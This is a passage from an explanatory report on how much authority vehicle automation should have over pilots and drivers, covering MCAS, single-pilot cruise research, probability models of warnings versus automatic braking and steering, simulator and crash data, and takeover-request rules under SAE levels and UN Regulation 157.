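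MCAS and Auto-GCAS both change an aircraft's path without the pilot's approval, but a false activation of MCAS is much more dangerous. Auto-GCAS makes the aircraft climb, which is normally safe even when it is unnecessary, whereas false activations of MCAS soon after take-off pushed the aircraft towards the ground. Their benefits also differ, since Auto-GCAS acts when the pilot is seconds from a fatal crash, while MCAS mainly corrected how the aircraft handled in manoeuvres that airline pilots seldom fly. Designers of such systems have to consider the effects of a false activation as well as those of a failure to act.

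Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree significantly. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, on condition that pilots trained for the problem in a simulator. The MAX accidents are strong evidence against letting a machine act without consent on the basis of one sensor and an optimistic estimate of the pilot's reactions. They do not show that machines should never act without consent, since the revised MCAS still does.

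### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Automatic descents and automatic responses to TCAS alerts would become more important if fewer pilots were awake to take over. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which is called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Airlines could then carry fewer pilots on long flights, which now need extra crew so that pilots can rest. A later step would be single-pilot operations (SiPO), with one pilot for the whole flight.

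European rules require two pilots on all jets that carry paying passengers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research, including trials in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators, into whether eMCO could be as safe as current two-pilot operations. EASA concluded that the research could not sufficiently show this with present cockpits. It listed five concerns: detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as using the toilet.

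Detecting incapacitation is the concern most directly related to human-centred automation, because Billings wanted the machine to monitor the human. Rutten and colleagues cite a study in which one pilot pretended to become subtly incapacitated. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, and a minute and a half on average. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect the full range of problems as well as another pilot could. A co-pilot can see sweating or confused behaviour and ask a question. A computer can look for missing control inputs, but a healthy pilot may make none for long periods in cruise. Eye-tracking cameras may fail in some lighting or when the pilot wears sunglasses, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies.

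Fatigue makes the problem worse. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a two-person crew, because grogginess after sleep can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The proposed procedures would make a newly woken pilot wait before taking part in decisions, but pilots in the trials found a fixed wait unrealistic in an emergency. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure, the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

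The loss of cross-checks was also evident in the simulator. A pilot who was alone during a medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. One error cannot establish how often this would happen, but it does show that a second pilot can catch mistakes as well as share the work.

Some results were more favourable. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had just been resting, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case. The trials were also small, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all the systems they planned to install, so it remains unclear whether a better cockpit could make eMCO safe enough.

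Rutten and colleagues assume that any aircraft approved for eMCO would follow TCAS instructions and start an emergency descent automatically. The lone pilot would monitor these manoeuvres and step in if they went wrong. This arrangement would give the automation more authority and leave fewer people to notice a fault like the one on the 737 MAX.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) described the agency's conclusion as a pause. EASA plans to develop a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and to use it first in aircraft with two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show that the technology improves safety. This order is sensible because the second pilot can correct the system's mistakes while engineers learn how often it makes them.

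The two-pilot rule had not changed by late 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes the agency moving towards specific requirements for artificial intelligence in aviation as companies demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. In the United States, the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended a practice that had let some pilots fly certain two-pilot Cessna business jets alone for more than forty years. The agency cited safety concerns and widespread failure to comply with the exemptions. Those jets have much less automation than a new airliner would, but the decision shows that conditions attached to single-pilot flying can fail if nobody enforces them.

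In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign against eMCO, bringing in unions of cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers. The federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* calls the proposal cost-cutting and argues that a lone pilot has no backup. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers have in selling aircraft that are cheaper to operate, but the EASA research largely supports the unions on backup.

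## Should a car warn its driver or act on its own?

A warning can prevent a crash only if the driver responds to it, and in the 359 Japanese collisions mentioned earlier, 37.9% of drivers neither braked nor steered. Inagaki reports that 5.6% only steered, 13.9% both steered and braked, and the rest only braked. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis chose these crashes because it had detailed records of each, including the car's speed when the driver sensed danger and at impact.

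Inagaki compares two designs for such crashes. Both warn the driver and tighten the seat belts when a collision looks possible. The first does nothing more, so a driver who does not react will crash. The second pulls the belts tighter and brakes if the driver is late to respond.

### A model of a driver who fails to brake

The crash data show how drivers fail, but a car that brakes by itself can also make mistakes. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) includes both kinds of failure in a probability model that compares support by warning, where the car alerts the driver to brake, with support by action, where the car brakes for the driver.

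The car first judges whether the traffic situation is dangerous, for example because the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. If so, it checks whether the driver is already braking. It steps in only if it finds both danger and an inactive driver. The main results depend on four probabilities:

- *d* is the chance that the car recognises a dangerous situation.
- *r* is the chance that it recognises that an inactive driver is inactive.
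- *w* is the chance that a driver who gets a warning responds well enough to avoid the crash.
- *f* is the chance that the car mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one.

When the situation is dangerous and the driver is inactive:

chance that a warning prevents the crash = d × r × w

chance that automatic braking prevents the crash = d × r

Since *w* cannot be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many crashes as a warning. The difference is *d* × *r* × (1 − *w*), which is zero only if every driver responds in time.

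When the situation is safe and the driver is rightly not braking, the chance of a false intervention is f × r for both kinds of support. The car may also step in when the driver is already braking, giving an unnecessary warning or braking harder than the driver expects. This should be rare because the car's electronics can easily detect that the driver is braking.

An example with invented figures shows how these probabilities combine. Suppose that out of a million encounters with other vehicles, ten are dangerous and involve an inactive driver, while the rest are safe and require no braking. Let *d* be 0.95, *r* 0.99, *w* 0.6 and *f* 1 in 10,000.

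| Per million encounters | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 10 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.6 = 5.6 | 10 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 9.4 |
| Crashes not prevented | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| False interventions | 99 | 99 |

Automatic braking prevents 3.8 more crashes, but it also turns 99 false warnings into false brakings. A false warning is annoying, but a false braking could cause a rear-end collision. In this example, automatic braking does more good than harm if the average false braking does less than about 1/26 as much damage as a crash (3.8 ÷ 99). If false detections were ten times as common, the limit would be about 1/260.

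The comparison still overstates the benefit of warnings because it treats *w* as fixed. Only about one warning in 12 is genuine in this example, and drivers who hear so many false ones may stop responding. If *w* fell to 0.3, warnings would prevent only 2.8 crashes. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's trust in the same way, though a driver who finds it annoying enough could switch it off.

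The model also overestimates the benefit of automatic braking because it assumes that braking, once triggered, always prevents the crash. On a wet road at high speed, braking may only reduce the impact.

Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that a car could reduce false detections by waiting as long as possible to collect more information before judging the situation. Waiting suits automatic braking better than warnings, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. Designers who want effective warnings must therefore accept more false ones.

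Most cars with automatic braking warn the driver first and brake later. With the figures above, drivers would prevent 5.6 crashes after the warning and the car would prevent the other 3.8, provided it could still brake in time. Waiting lets an attentive driver keep control for longer and gives the car better information when it brakes.

### Errors that occur together

Multiplying *d* by *r* assumes that the car's two judgements fail independently. For a driver who fails to brake, this assumption makes little difference. If the car detects 95% of dangers and 99% of inactive drivers, it gets both right in 94% to 95% of cases, however the errors overlap, and so would prevent between 9.4 and 9.5 of the ten crashes.

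A more serious problem is that the car and the driver may fail in the same conditions. At night, for instance, a driver may not brake for a pedestrian because the pedestrian is hard to see, and the car's camera may miss the pedestrian for the same reason. The model uses the car's detection rate across all dangerous situations, but it should use the rate in situations where the driver has failed.

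Suppose the car detects 99% of dangers in daylight and 75% in darkness. If five-sixths of dangerous situations occur in daylight, it detects 95% overall, as in the example. But if eight of the ten situations with an inactive driver occur in darkness, the car detects only about 80% of them. Automatic braking then prevents 7.9 crashes instead of 9.4, and warnings prevent 4.7 instead of 5.6. Braking still prevents more crashes than warnings, but both prevent fewer than the average detection rate would imply.

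There is good evidence that pedestrian braking systems perform poorly in the dark. David Harkey, president of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said the institute's research had found this (Carrier Management, 2024). A 2022 IIHS study found that these systems reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall, but it found no benefit on unlit roads at night.

False detections can also cluster. A guardrail that triggers a false detection once may do so every time the car passes it. A driver who commutes past it could get several false brakings a week, while most other drivers get none. An average of 99 per million encounters would not show this difference.

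### A driver who changes lane into danger

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, a driver is about to make a dangerous lane change because they have not noticed a faster vehicle coming up from behind. The car now makes its judgements in the opposite order, first looking for signs that the driver intends to change lane and then checking whether the lane is clear.

Recognising an intention is harder than detecting pressure on a brake pedal. In *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support*, Itoh describes a method that counts how often a lorry driver looks in the side mirror. In simulator tests, drivers glanced at it much more often from about 10 seconds before they began to change lane. But a driver may also check the mirror without intending to change lane.

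If the car classifies a lane change as dangerous, it can warn the driver or use hard or soft protection, as Airbus and Boeing do to limit pilots' inputs. In a car, hard protection temporarily cancels the driver's steering, while soft protection makes the wheel heavier but lets the driver overpower it.

Let *a* be the chance that the car recognises the lane change and *u* the chance that it recognises the danger. Hard protection prevents the crash with probability *a* × *u*. For soft protection or a warning, this is multiplied by the chance that the driver gives up the lane change. Hard protection is therefore the most effective in the model because, like automatic braking, it does not need the driver's agreement.

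Warnings, soft protection and hard protection are equally likely to step in when a lane change is actually safe. A warning then annoys the driver, soft protection makes the driver steer harder, and hard protection stops the manoeuvre. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can make such errors very rare. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and drivers disagree about how large a gap is safe.

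Protection has an advantage over warnings when the driver is not trying to change lane. If the car wrongly detects an intention to change lane and makes the wheel heavier, a driver who is going straight may never notice, but they would hear a false warning.

Independence matters more here than in the braking case. A false intervention when the driver is staying in lane and the next lane is clear requires two errors at once, and Inagaki and Sheridan regard the chance of this as negligible if the errors are independent. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance, independent errors would coincide once in 10,000 cases, but errors with a shared cause could coincide as often as once in 100. Bad weather could be a shared cause if it affected both the sensors that monitor the road and the driver's behaviour. The Kia owner's manual section *Limitations of Blind-Spot Collision-Avoidance Assist* warns that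 heavy snow, heavy rain or a dirty sensor can make the system fail or operate unexpectedly.

Inagaki (2018) gives an example of how hard protection could cause a crash. A petrol tanker brakes suddenly just ahead of a car. The car's driver cannot stop in time and swerves without checking the next lane. The system detects a vehicle approaching in that lane and cancels the steering. Baffled that the car keeps going straight, the driver turns the wheel further and hits the tanker. With soft protection, the driver could have forced the wheel round.

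The example shows the risk of a machine that checks for only one danger. Swerving may still have been wrong, since the driver might have hit the other vehicle instead. A system that monitored both lanes could compare the two collisions, but it would need more information and authority than one that monitors only the blind spot.

### What happened in the driving simulator

Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested both cases on a moving-base simulator. Ten students aged 21 to 24 drove at about 80 km/h on a simulated motorway with two lanes in each direction. They also answered a new mental arithmetic sum every three seconds, a task meant to reduce their awareness of the traffic.

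In one scenario, roadworks closed the driver's lane while a faster car was approaching in the blind spot. The driver had either no support, a spoken warning or hard protection. In another, a faster car cut in ahead and braked sharply, and the support was either a warning or automatic braking. Each driver went through each scenario twice with each kind of support.

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) reported on the same three kinds of condition (no support, warning and action). It found both kinds of support effective, but drivers' acceptance varied with the situation. Drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them.

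The same three researchers then compared soft protection with a warning when drivers had little time or information (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008, *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*). Itoh gives the collision counts, which the table shows alongside those from 2006.

| Situation | No support | Warning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change with a car in the blind spot (2006) | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20, hard protection |
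| Car cuts in and brakes (2006) | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20, automatic braking |
| Lane change with a car in the blind spot | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10, soft protection |
| The same, with another car visible in the mirror | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10, soft protection |
| The same, with the visible car far away | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10, soft protection |

In the 2006 lane changes, both kinds of support reduced collisions significantly, but hard protection did not do better than the warning. There were three collisions with hard protection and one with the warning, a difference too small to show that hard protection did worse. Inagaki and Itoh do not explain the three collisions, which the model would not predict if the system worked perfectly. All the drivers began without support, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

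When the other car cut in, only automatic braking was significantly better than no support. There were no collisions with automatic braking and two with the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inagaki and Sheridan later wrote that warnings were not effective enough, compared with automatic action, when drivers disregarded them. That must be true of any warning, and the 2006 collision counts do not show that drivers often disregarded the warnings.

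The tests of soft protection revealed a different kind of failure, in which a driver felt the system's support but overrode it for a reason that seemed sensible. The driver could see one car in the mirror but not another in the blind spot. Itoh thinks that the driver, who crashed despite the heavier steering, believed the system was reacting to the visible car. Itoh proposes telling the driver which vehicle the system has detected, perhaps by turning the side mirror to show it.

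### Do drivers accept hard protection?

In the 2006 experiment, drivers rated the warning and hard protection as about equally effective, but their acceptability ratings differed significantly. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that the warning was preferable for lane changes. When another car cut in, drivers accepted both automatic braking and the warning, and Inagaki and Itoh preferred braking.

Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Surprise could also explain the result. When a car brakes by itself, the driver can usually see the vehicle ahead, but a driver whose steering has no effect may not know why.

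Later experiments gave a different answer. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared a warning, soft protection and hard protection for lane changes with a vehicle in the blind spot. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. In results published in 2014, drivers again found hard protection as acceptable as soft protection. The warning and soft protection prevented about the same number of collisions.

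These findings weaken the idea that drivers will always reject a machine that overrules them. They are not conclusive, because a small experiment can miss a real difference in acceptance, and drivers in a simulator lose nothing when the system wrongly blocks a lane change. An owner who misses a motorway exit because of a false detection may be less willing to accept the system.

Acceptance may also depend on how well drivers understand the system. In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh studied how drivers' understanding of what a system can do affects their performance and trust. They compared two systems for critical lane changes, one of which changed the friction of the steering wheel.

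Japan's official guidelines favour soft protection. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, describes the Advanced Safety Vehicle project, in which government, industry and universities have worked on driver assistance since 1991. The project's guidelines require an assistance system to act in line with the driver's intent and to let the driver override it, and hard protection does neither.

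### Drivers who rely on the machine too much

Japanese regulators were also cautious because drivers might stop paying attention if they expected the car to save them. When Itoh wrote in 2008, Japan did not allow a car to brake automatically to avoid a crash. Manufacturers could sell emergency braking only to reduce the damage, so a system that could have prevented some crashes had to brake too late to do so.

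A computer simulation that Inagaki describes supports the concern about inattention but not the remedy. The simulated driver moved between five psychological states, from inactive to overexcited, and used adaptive cruise control that could match only moderate braking by the vehicle ahead. In peaceful traffic, the cruise control kept working well, so the driver came to rely on it and became less alert. Then the vehicle ahead braked harder than the cruise control could match.

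The researchers ran 3,000 simulations over a range of traffic conditions and compared three designs:

- The car tells the driver to brake hard (level 4 on Sheridan's scale).
- The car tells the driver to brake, and brakes itself if the driver does not respond within a set time (level 6).
- The car brakes at the same moment as it alerts the driver (level 6.5).

The first design led to significantly more collisions with the vehicle ahead than either of the others, and the third led to none. So if drivers become inattentive, limiting the car to warnings makes the consequences worse.

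The simulation cannshow that real drivers lose attention in this way, because its designers built that tendency into the model. The Volvo test-track study gives better evidence, since many of its drivers hit the obstacle after trusting the car to act. The simulation also counted only collisions with the vehicle ahead, so it left out the main disadvantage of braking immediately, which is the risk of being hit from behind.

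Warnings can also cause over-reliance. Itoh describes an experiment in which distracted drivers followed a vehicle that sometimes braked hard. At the hardest braking, 0.65 g, they had 10 collisions in 200 trials without a warning and none with an early warning. However, the early warning seemed to get them into the habit of braking when they heard the alarm instead of when they saw danger. In related work, drivers who had become used to early alarms braked significantly later when the alarm failed to sound.

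Itoh and Inagaki also tried delaying the warning until the moment when each driver would normally brake. Drivers kept their usual habits but had 3 collisions in the 200 trials. Designers therefore face a difficult choice between an early warning, which is safer as long as it works, and a later one, which does less harm when it fails. If warnings can make drivers less careful, regulators cannot prevent over-reliance just by banning cars from braking on their own.

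Inagaki (2011) argues that drivers are less likely to over-rely on emergency braking than on cruise control. He distinguishes overtrust, which is wrongly judging a system to be trustworthy, from over-reliance, which is acting on that judgement. Drivers see cruise control work every day and can turn their attention to other things while it runs. Emergency braking activates rarely and for only a few seconds, so relying on it brings no such benefit. A driver who noticed it failing would also have no time to correct the failure.

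This argument is convincing for the seconds in which the car is braking, but over-reliance can begin much earlier. A driver who believes that the car will stop for any obstacle may spend longer looking at a phone on every journey. The driver then benefits from relying on the system during all the hours in which nothing happens. Field data are a better test than reasoning, because they include any crashes caused by drivers becoming careless.

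### Results on the road

In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared US crash rates for cars with and without forward collision warning and automatic braking. Cars with only the warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars with neither system, and cars with both did so 50% less often. Automatic braking therefore prevented many crashes that a warning alone did not, as the model predicts.

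The warning's benefit was 54% of the combined benefit, close to the made-up response rate of 60% in the example above. The similarity is partly luck, because the two groups of cars differed in other ways, including their sensors. People who paid extra for a safety system may also have driven more carefully.

PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government that pools vehicle and crash data, published a larger study in 2025. It found that automatic braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Automatic braking reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only about 9%. If it made drivers careless, the effect was too small to cancel its benefit in rear-end crashes.

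False braking is harder to measure, because a car that brakes for nothing usually causes no crash and leaves no police report. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of unexpected braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. Most drivers never complain to a regulator, so the true number of false brakings was probably much higher. Complaints can reveal a defect, but they are too incomplete to use for estimating *f* in the model.

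### What the rules require in late 2026

United Nations rules allow a car to act without its driver's consent. UN Regulation 152, which the EU and Japan apply, has set standards for automatic emergency braking in cars and vans since 2020. In good conditions, a car must avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to about 40 km/h, and at higher speeds it must reduce the impact. The driver can interrupt the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator hard, so the system resembles soft protection. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to brake automatically for vehicles ahead, and since July 2026 for pedestrians and cyclists too.

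Under the UN rules, the warning must normally come at least 0.8 seconds before the car brakes, which is less time than many drivers need to react. Those drivers mainly learn from the warning what the car is about to do, as at level 6.5.

The US standard, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, is more demanding and covers almost all new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimates that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

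False or unwanted braking is harder to avoid at high speed. With the braking and swerving figures used earlier for a dry road, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h must brake 0.8 seconds before impact, while a driver needs 0.9 seconds to swerve round it. By then it is too late to steer, so automatic braking does not override a driver who had a better plan. At 100 km/h the car must brake 2 seconds before impact, when an attentive driver could still wait another second and then steer past. The two times are equal at about 45 km/h. Above that speed, a car that is to stop without contact must sometimes brake before it is clear whether the driver has failed to act.

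The car industry objected to the US standard. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' group, said it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. NHTSA made only small changes in response. The amended rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected a pedestrian test. The alliance went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February while the government reviews the rule.

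On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline for large manufacturers to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, almost all new light vehicles already have automatic braking. But in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency has asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Its proposal would also require a way to check that a car can detect a fault in its own system and alert the driver.

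Safety groups oppose the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars that depend on automatic braking. Cars would still have automatic braking during the two-year delay, but there would be more crashes that better systems would have prevented, mainly at high speed and at night. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on how often the better systems would brake when there is no hazard, and NHTSA is still collecting that information.

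Heavy lorries are a useful comparison because their drivers are professionals. The EU has required automatic emergency braking on most new heavy lorries since 2015, long before it did so for cars. The United States has no such requirement yet, though Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* reports that the government plans to publish a revised proposal. Lorry drivers have more training than most motorists but no more time to react when the traffic ahead stops suddenly, and a loaded lorry usually takes longer to stop than a car.

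## Can a car safely hand control back to its driver?

Automatic braking takes control from a driver for a second or two. A car that drives itself for longer may have to hand control back when it meets roadworks, heavy rain or a sensor failure that it cannot deal with. The driver does not choose the moment and may not be ready. Airline crews can also fail to take over safely, as the crew of Air France Flight 447 did when their autopilot disconnected.

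### Who watches the road and who responds

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts systems into levels by what the car does and what it leaves to a person. Three of the levels matter most here.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Responding when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver, at once |
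| 3, conditional automation | Car | Car | Person in the driver's seat, after a request |
| 4, high automation | Car | Car | Car |

At levels 2, 3 and 4 the system works only in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in dry weather. At level 2 the driver has to notice whatever the car misses. At level 3 the driver may look away and do something else, but must take over when the car issues a request to intervene. The driver must also respond to an obvious fault, such as broken suspension, even if the car issues no request. At level 4 anyone in the car is a passenger and may sleep.

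The manufacturer assigns a system's SAE level according to the role it intends for the driver, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a better system. A slow level 4 shuttle on a closed campus may be far less capable than a level 2 car on a motorway. Inagaki suggests that "modes" would have been a better word than "levels". Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that the media and the public also use the levels, although SAE wrote them in language for technical experts.

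Level 3 is difficult in both ways Inagaki identified in 2006. The driver has an ordinary licence, has probably never practised taking over, and has only seconds to do it after looking up from a book or a screen. If the car gives 10 seconds' notice at 120 km/h, it travels 333 metres in that time. A level 2 driver may have even less time but is supposed to be watching already, though the 2018 test-track study suggests that watching is not always enough. At level 4, neither the driver's skill nor their reaction time matters while the system is driving.

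SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) sets out an examination for test drivers who take over from automated cars on behalf of test facilities and other organisations, but the owner of a level 3 car needs no such certificate.

### Four ways to hand over control

In 2018 Inagaki and Sheridan asked what a car should do if the driver does not respond to a request to take control. The 2016 version of SAE's standard assumed that a level 3 system would switch itself off an appropriate time after the request. Inagaki and Sheridan compared this timed switch-off with three alternatives based on Sheridan's scale of automation. Inagaki (2018) describes the alternatives and their consequences in *SAE J3016の自動運転レベル定義に潜む課題とその解消* ("Problems in SAE J3016's definitions of driving automation levels and how to resolve them").

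| Design | What the car tells the driver | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving (level 5 on Sheridan's scale) | Take over; the system will switch off once you are driving | The car keeps control and brings itself to a minimal risk condition |
| Veto (level 6) | Take over within *T* seconds, or refuse | The system switches off after *T* seconds |
| Countdown | Take over within *T* seconds | The system switches off after *T* seconds |
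| Immediate release (level 6.5) | Take over now; the system is switching off | The system switches off at once |

With the veto design, if the driver refuses to take control, the car also brings itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state such as being stopped. In the other cases where the system switches off and the driver has not taken over, nobody is controlling the car.

Inagaki (2018), in *RTI のメッセージデザインの期待効用* ("Expected utility of request-to-intervene message designs"), gives a formula for the expected utility of each design. Expected utility works like the expected loss in the take-off model, except that it also counts benefits. The outcomes have these values:

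- *a* is the benefit if the driver takes over.
- *b* is the benefit if the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition.
- *c* is the cost if nobody controls the car.

Let *p* be the chance that the driver takes over within *T* seconds, and *v* the chance that the driver uses the veto. Immediate release gives the driver less time, so the chance of taking over falls to *q*, and the benefit falls to *a*′ because a rushed driver controls the car less well. Then:

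U(keep driving) = *a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*)

U(veto) = *a* × *p* + *b* × *v* − *c* × (1 − *p* − *v*)

U(countdown) = *a* × *p* − *c* × (1 − *p*)

U(immediate release) = *a*′ × *q* − *c* × (1 − *q*)

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that *p* is the same in the first three designs, since the driver gets the same request and the same time. Subtracting each formula from the one above it gives the ranking:

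keep driving − veto = (*b* + *c*) × (1 − *p* − *v*)

veto − countdown = (*b* + *c*) × *v*

countdown − immediate release = (*a* × *p* − *a*′ × *q*) + *c* × (*p* − *q*)

Each of these differences must be zero or positive. Having the car keep control is better than offering the driver a veto if some drivers would neither take over nor refuse. Offering a veto is better than a countdown alone if some drivers would use the veto. A countdown is better than immediate release because more drivers take over, and they do so more competently.

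Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 6, *c* is 100 and *a*′ is 7. Out of 100 drivers, 90 take over in time, and another 6 refuse with the veto design. Only 60 manage to take over after an immediate release.

| Design | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 10 × 0.90 + 6 × 0.10 | 9.6 |
| Veto | 10 × 0.90 + 6 × 0.06 − 100 × 0.04 | 5.4 |
| Countdown | 10 × 0.90 − 100 × 0.10 | −1.0 |
| Immediate release | 7 × 0.60 − 100 × 0.40 | −35.8 |

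*p* may differ between designs, because drivers who know that the car can drive safely without them may be slower to put down their phones. With these numbers, that would not change the ranking, because keeping control would still be worth 6 even if no driver ever responded.

The value of *b* is a more serious weakness. The first three designs keep their ranking whenever a controlled stop is better than an uncontrolled car, which is hard to dispute. But the car may issue a takeover request because something has failed. If it has lost the sensors it needs to steer, its attempt to stop may be little better than having nobody in control, and the three designs are then almost equally bad. The result therefore supports backup sensors and brakes as much as it supports a particular message.

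The model also treats all takeovers within a design as equally good. A startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding the situation, and automation that switches off when it detects hands on the wheel would then hand over control too early.

Inagaki and Sheridan then considered a car that slows down as soon as it issues the request. Slowing gives the driver more time and may draw their attention. If it raised *p* from 90% to 95%, the countdown design would gain 5.5 points, because each extra takeover avoids an uncontrolled car. The design that keeps driving would gain only 0.2 points, and it would lose by encouraging a takeover if the driver were worse than the car at handling the situation (*a* less than *b*). Comparing *a* with *b* expresses operator quality numerically, and it is not obvious which is larger for a distracted amateur.

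### Is there a missing level?

Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that level 3, as SAE defined it in 2016, was not a sensible goal. Their best design matched "High Automation" in SAE's 2014 edition, in which the car prompted the driver to take over and handled the situation itself if the driver did not. It did not fit the 2016 definitions of level 3, where the driver is the fallback, or level 4, where the driver is not expected to respond at all. Inagaki therefore proposed either restoring the old definition between levels 3 and 4 or rewriting level 3 to include it.

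SAE did neither, but the 2021 edition leaves a smaller gap. A level 3 system must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a request to take over. If the driver still does not respond, the vehicle may have a "failure mitigation strategy" that stops it in its lane with the hazard lights on. SAE classes this as a function of the vehicle, outside both the driving system and the scope of the levels. A level 3 system may also pull over by itself when there is a clear hard shoulder, even if it cannot guarantee doing so everywhere.

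The 2021 edition also gives, as an example of level 4, a motorway system that alerts the person in the driver's seat before the motorway ends and stops safely if that person is asleep. In practice this is very close to Inagaki and Sheridan's best design. The remaining difference is whether the driver has a duty to respond, which affects legal liability more than how the car behaves in the next 10 seconds.

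The chair of the committee that writes the standard took a similar view of emergencies in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). The chair said that a level 3 car has to manage every safety- and time-critical situation before it hands control to the driver. On this reading, the request to intervene is meant for problems that don't need an immediate response.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

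The SAE levels are only definitions, but *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, the main kind of level 3 system approved in countries that apply UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the original version, in force from January 2021, covered motorway-type roads at up to 60 km/h. The 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

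The regulation calls the car's request for the driver to intervene a "transition demand", and the car must keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. The warning must intensify within 4 seconds. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It slows with its hazard lights on, usually at no more than 4 m/s². If there is a severe fault, the car can start the manoeuvre immediately.

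Inagaki and Sheridan ranked this design first. When the system can predict that it will have to stop driving, for instance because the motorway is about to end, the design requires it to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody takes over. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so unless it slows down earlier, the system must issue the demand more than half a kilometre ahead. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

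Films and other entertainment on the car's own screens must stop as soon as the car issues a transition demand, according to UNECE. The car must also check that the driver is available by looking for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it detects too few, it warns the driver, and it issues a transition demand if the warning doesn't help within 15 seconds. When the driver takes hold of the wheel during a demand, the system switches off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. This reduces the danger of handing control to someone who has merely grabbed the wheel.

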